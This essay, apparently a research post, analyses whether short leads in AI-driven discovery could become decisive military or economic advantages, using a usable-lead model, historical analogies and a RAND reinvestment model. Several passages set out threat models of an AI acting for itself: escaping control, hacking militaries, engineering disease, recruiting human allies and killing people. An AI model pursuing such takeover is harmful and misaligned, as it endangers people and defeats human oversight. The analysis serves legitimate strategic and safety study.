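If a discovery takes ten years to put to use, it helps nobody for ten years. After that, the leader's advantage over its rivals depends mainly on how long it has the discovery before they do.

A simple model of our own, which comes from none of the works cited, makes this more precise. The discovery lead is the time between the leader making a discovery and its rival making or copying it. Each side then needs some time to put the discovery to use, and absorption limits set this delay. The usable lead, the time between one side putting the discovery to use and its rival doing so, is

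usable lead = discovery lead + rival's delay in use − leader's delay in use.

All the figures in these examples are in months:

| Case | Discovery lead | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides face the same delay | 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| The rival copies the discovery after 3 months | 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Only the rival faces a long delay | 6 | 2 | 24 | 28 |
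| Only the rival faces a long delay, but it copies | 3 | 2 | 24 | 25 |
| The rival is quicker to put discoveries to use | 6 | 24 | 12 | −6 |

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a discovery normally takes two years to put to use. If both sides face that delay, the lead is still six months. If the leader can cut its own delay to two months, its lead grows to 28 months. Absorption limits therefore protect other people only if they slow the leader too, or if they give rivals time to copy the discovery or interfere with its use.

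Copying helps much less when the delays are unequal. If a rival steals the discovery after three months but needs two years to build what it requires, it remains 25 months behind a leader that needed only two months. Secrecy can also remove the protection that rivals would otherwise get from a long delay for the leader. Suppose a rival learns of the discovery only when the leader first uses it, and then copies it at once. The discovery lead equals the leader's delay, so the two cancel out and the usable lead is the rival's delay.

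The lead in discovery may be very short, as it was when Anthropic and OpenAI posted their rival proofs five hours apart. When two companies are that close, almost all of any usable lead would have to come from one acting faster than the other.

For an AI acting for itself, the rival is everyone else, and their delay could be very long if they couldn't understand the discovery at all. The AI's own delay could be close to zero for a discovery it could use inside a computer, or years for one that needed a new kind of factory.

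### How long it takes to win

A usable lead of 28 months is decisive only if the leader can win in less than 28 months. In an essay, pimpale calls the time needed to win the "breakout time" and asks whether an employee who controlled a superhuman AI for only a few hours could use it to take over, or whether the leaders of a military coup could if they held it for a few days.

The United States had a usable four-year lead in nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Some senior officers wanted to attack while it lasted. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and replacing the bombs quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. We can't know who was right, but the United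 States had few bombs in the first years, so production capacity limited the leading country too. American leaders were also unwilling to kill so many people, but an AI might not be.

A rival that can block a discovery doesn't have to match it. In April 1915, the German army released chlorine near Ypres and opened a gap several miles wide in the French line, but had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Allied soldiers had crude masks within weeks, while the British took five months to use gas themselves. The leader's window is therefore the usable lead or the time until an effective countermeasure, whichever is shorter.

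Some capabilities work even if everyone knows about them, since a credible threat may be enough to make others give way. Others, such as a hidden swarm of drones, are useless once the target finds out. Absorption limits matter more for these covert capabilities, because the longer they take to build, the more chances other people have to notice.

### The Gulf War

The best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

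Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He expects superhuman AI to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's 20 to 30. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

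A serious weakness of the comparison is that the coalition's lead was in weapons it already had, which American factories had built over many years and soldiers had trained with. An AI that made thirty years' worth of discoveries in three would give its owner thirty years' worth of designs, but the owner would match the coalition only if factories and armies could keep up. In our model's terms, Aschenbrenner applies a result about usable leads to discovery leads.

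He concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down, but replies that nobody would need "godlike" advances to win, and that robot factories could produce weapons in enormous numbers. That reply depends on how quickly production could double. He suggests, more convincingly, that the first superhuman AIs might be enough before anyone deployed them widely, because they could shut down older militaries by hacking. Such an attack would avoid most absorption limits, but it would still have to reach weapons kept off any network and disable enough nuclear forces to prevent retaliation.

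The Gulf War is also poor evidence about domination. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States removed him in 2003, but Mateusz counts that war, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, among the cases where a far stronger country failed to impose the political result it wanted. Even an army that wins every battle can need the cooperation of the people it has beaten. An AI that had robots to do its work and did not mind killing people would need much less cooperation.

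### The conquistadors

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that someone could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. His case doesn't depend on new weapons.

When Hernán Cortés began his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, 16 cannons and 13 boats. He also had 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats, and they lost. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

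The Spaniards brought steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, which Europeans had used for generations, so they had no delay in using them. The Aztecs could capture a sword or a horse, but they could not start making steel or breeding cavalry horses before the war ended. This large difference in delays gave the Spaniards a usable lead that lasted longer than they needed to win, although they had discovered nothing new.

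Smallpox is the most obvious objection. It killed a great many people on all sides and left the Aztec army in disorder. An AI couldn't count on similar luck, though it might try to engineer a disease. Kokotajlo's third case avoids this objection, but it involved capturing ports rather than empires. Afonso de Albuquerque took important ports for Portugal around the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

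Another objection is that most of Cortés's army was not Spanish. In the discussion on Katja Grace's post, Kokotajlo accepted this and argued that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This matters for uptake because the Tlaxcalans did not have to understand how Cortés made steel to join him. They joined because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and they did not foresee that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and rule them.

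The weakness I find more troubling—

the choice of cases—is that all three are successes. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida with the same technology, and only four survived. The conquests are good evidence that a small force with existing tools can sometimes bring down an empire, but they don't show how often it would succeed. Kokotajlo has since read more of the history, and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

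The essay by pimpale predicts that the first technology to give anyone a decisive advantage will probably be one that people already foresee. An AI would reach the easier technologies first, and whoever found one that was good enough would risk losing their lead by waiting for something better. This fits well with the point that an AI could start with discoveries within reach.

### How armies adopt technology

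Research on military innovation gives the best evidence that absorption limits would constrain a state. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses throughout an economy. They argue that such technologies change military power only after a long delay, through many separate innovations and partly by making civilian industry more productive. Countries benefit most when their armed forces can draw on a strong industrial base in the new technology.

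If this is right, the country that makes the discoveries may not gain the most from them. A country with better laboratories but weaker factories could lead in discovery and still end up behind.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine and argues that its effects will depend on how militaries decide to use it. His earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains differences between countries by their "adoption capacity", meaning their money and their ability to change how an organization works. According to a summary by the consulting firm Scrum Inc., great powers will spend enormous sums on innovations that don't require them to rethink what they do.

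For example, Britain was the first country to use tanks, in 1916. But by 1940 Germany had worked out better ways to combine them with radios and aircraft, and it defeated France in six weeks. Britain and France had plenty of tanks but had not reorganized their armies around them to the same extent.

Recent work finds similar problems in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames decades of military superiority for entrenched habits and slow bureaucracy, and adds that the country's industrial base has deteriorated. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would lead in AI while their government lagged in using it, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster.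 That is the last case in the table, where the side that discovers something first uses it after its rival does.

The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI ideas spread so quickly that the advantage now belongs to whoever fields them fastest. But it attributes this spread to researchers publishing their ideas, releasing models openly and moving between countries. A government that kept a superhuman AI secret could prevent much of this spread.

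These studies may also overstate the delay in an emergency. The Carnegie Endowment expects a total war with an equal opponent to remove most of the barriers. The studies also describe people changing human organizations. A superhuman AI could plan the reorganization, write the training manuals and operate unmanned weapons itself, so fewer officers would have to learn anything new. Somebody would still have to agree to give it the weapons. The research is therefore strong evidence about states as they are now, weaker evidence about a state that let an AI run its forces, and hardly any evidence about an AI acting for itself.

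### Rivals close behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a state could get far enough ahead in the first place. AI progress may be more continuous than people often imagine, with no level that gives a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. A country with a level 30 AI might overwhelm one with a level 15 AI, yet have no decisive advantage over one with a level 29 AI.

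Rivals could also stay close by stealing the leader's AI. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can keep out the most determined states. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead would be decisive, agrees that China could steal the key algorithms or the AI itself unless the companies improve their security. Stealing the AI matters more than copying one discovery, because the rival could use the AI to make further discoveries. The rival would still need enough computing power to run the AI, and would not get the leader's factories.

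Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. A long delay in use makes this easier by giving them more time to notice what is coming and act, but it also makes war more likely. As Patell and Guest explain, a government that feared for its country's survival might attack first even if a decisive advantage was technically impossible, because it would act on what it believed.

On the other hand, a long delay might reduce the temptation to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models the winner's advantage as a value between 0 (no advantage) and 1 (winner takes all), which depends partly on how fast winning turns into military power. If governments expected that to take many years, they would have less to gain from coming first and less to fear from coming second.

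An intelligence explosion is the obvious way for a leader to escape its rivals, since it could turn a lead of a few months into many levels of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This is a good reason for a state not to race, but it should give everyone else little reassurance, because an AI that escaped control might have the advantage instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and warn that any analysis that omits this possibility is drastically incomplete.

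### A lead that grows

Our model treats each discovery separately, but a leader could use the income from one discovery to pay for the next. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models when such reinvestment would make an early lead grow instead of fade.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader begins with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Sytsma assumes that AI can do all the work people do, works reliably, and stays under control. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

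Once the temporary advantage has faded, and if there is plenty of hardware, the main equations reduce to

change in *x* = *ax* + *bz*

change in *z* = *cx* + *dz*.

Here *x* is the gap in the quality of AI and *z* is the gap in its use. The number *b* measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. Gaps in use tend to close, so *d* is negative. The sign of *a* matters most. It is negative if the follower catches up by learning and imitation, which depends partly on its absorptive capacity. It is positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion.

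Even if *a* is negative, the lead grows when *bc* is larger than *ad*. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *d* are both −0.2 and *b* and *c* are both 0.9, so *bc* is 0.81 and *ad* is 0.04. The lead grows even though the follower is good at catching up. In another, *bc* is 0.005 and *ad* is about 0.06, and the lead disappears.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. That gap appeared in 39 to 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and in 58 to 62 percent with a two-year one, depending on how quickly investment responded. So a three-month head start was often enough to produce the gap, and a two-year one helped less than we might expect.

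These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The published counts imply that nearly four in five runs with an intelligence explosion ended in such a gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the others. The result depends mostly on whether better AI widens its own lead, which is an input to the model rather than a prediction.

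In the model, slow investment made extreme gaps less common within 20 years but hardly changed how often the blocs converged, so it mostly delayed those gaps. Hardware shortages could even help the leader. They slowed both blocs at first, but a richer leader could afford to build enough hardware to end its shortage sooner, while the poorer bloc remained constrained. The extra hardware then made the leader richer still. Of the 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, 80 did so in this way.

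Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower waited to act until the leader was five times as rich. A moderately strong package of measures to slow the leader's AI and restrict its hardware prevented 68 percent of the hundredfold gaps that didn't involve an intelligence explosion, but only 6 percent of those that did. Even the gaps that involved one took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold.

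Sytsma takes no position on whether a hundredfold gap in income would lead to world domination. A country a hundred times poorer than its rival could still deter an attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive it.

### Defending against an unfamiliar attack

Absorption limits also apply to defense. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome. That is plausible for the kinds of attack that defenders already understand. The Allies could improvise masks in 1915 because every chemist knew what chlorine was. If an attack relied on a discovery that defenders could not connect to anything they knew, they might not know which countermeasure would work, or even that they were under attack.

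Defenders also often have more to do. Someone who finds a weakness in a common encryption method can exploit it as soon as they have a working program, whereas defenders must replace the method in every system that uses it. The move to post-quantum cryptography is taking years, even though experts understand the problem and already have replacements.

People can sometimes defend themselves against an attack they don't understand by disconnecting computers, spreading out their forces or threatening to retaliate. But disconnecting a power grid or a banking system does a lot of damage, and a threat to retaliate works only if the defender can tell who is responsible.

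A country whose own AI was only slightly behind would be in a much better position, because that AI might recognize the attack and explain how to stop it. This is another reason a state would struggle to dominate rivals that had nearly caught up. An AI acting for itself might face no such defender if the only other AIs able to understand its methods were copies of it.
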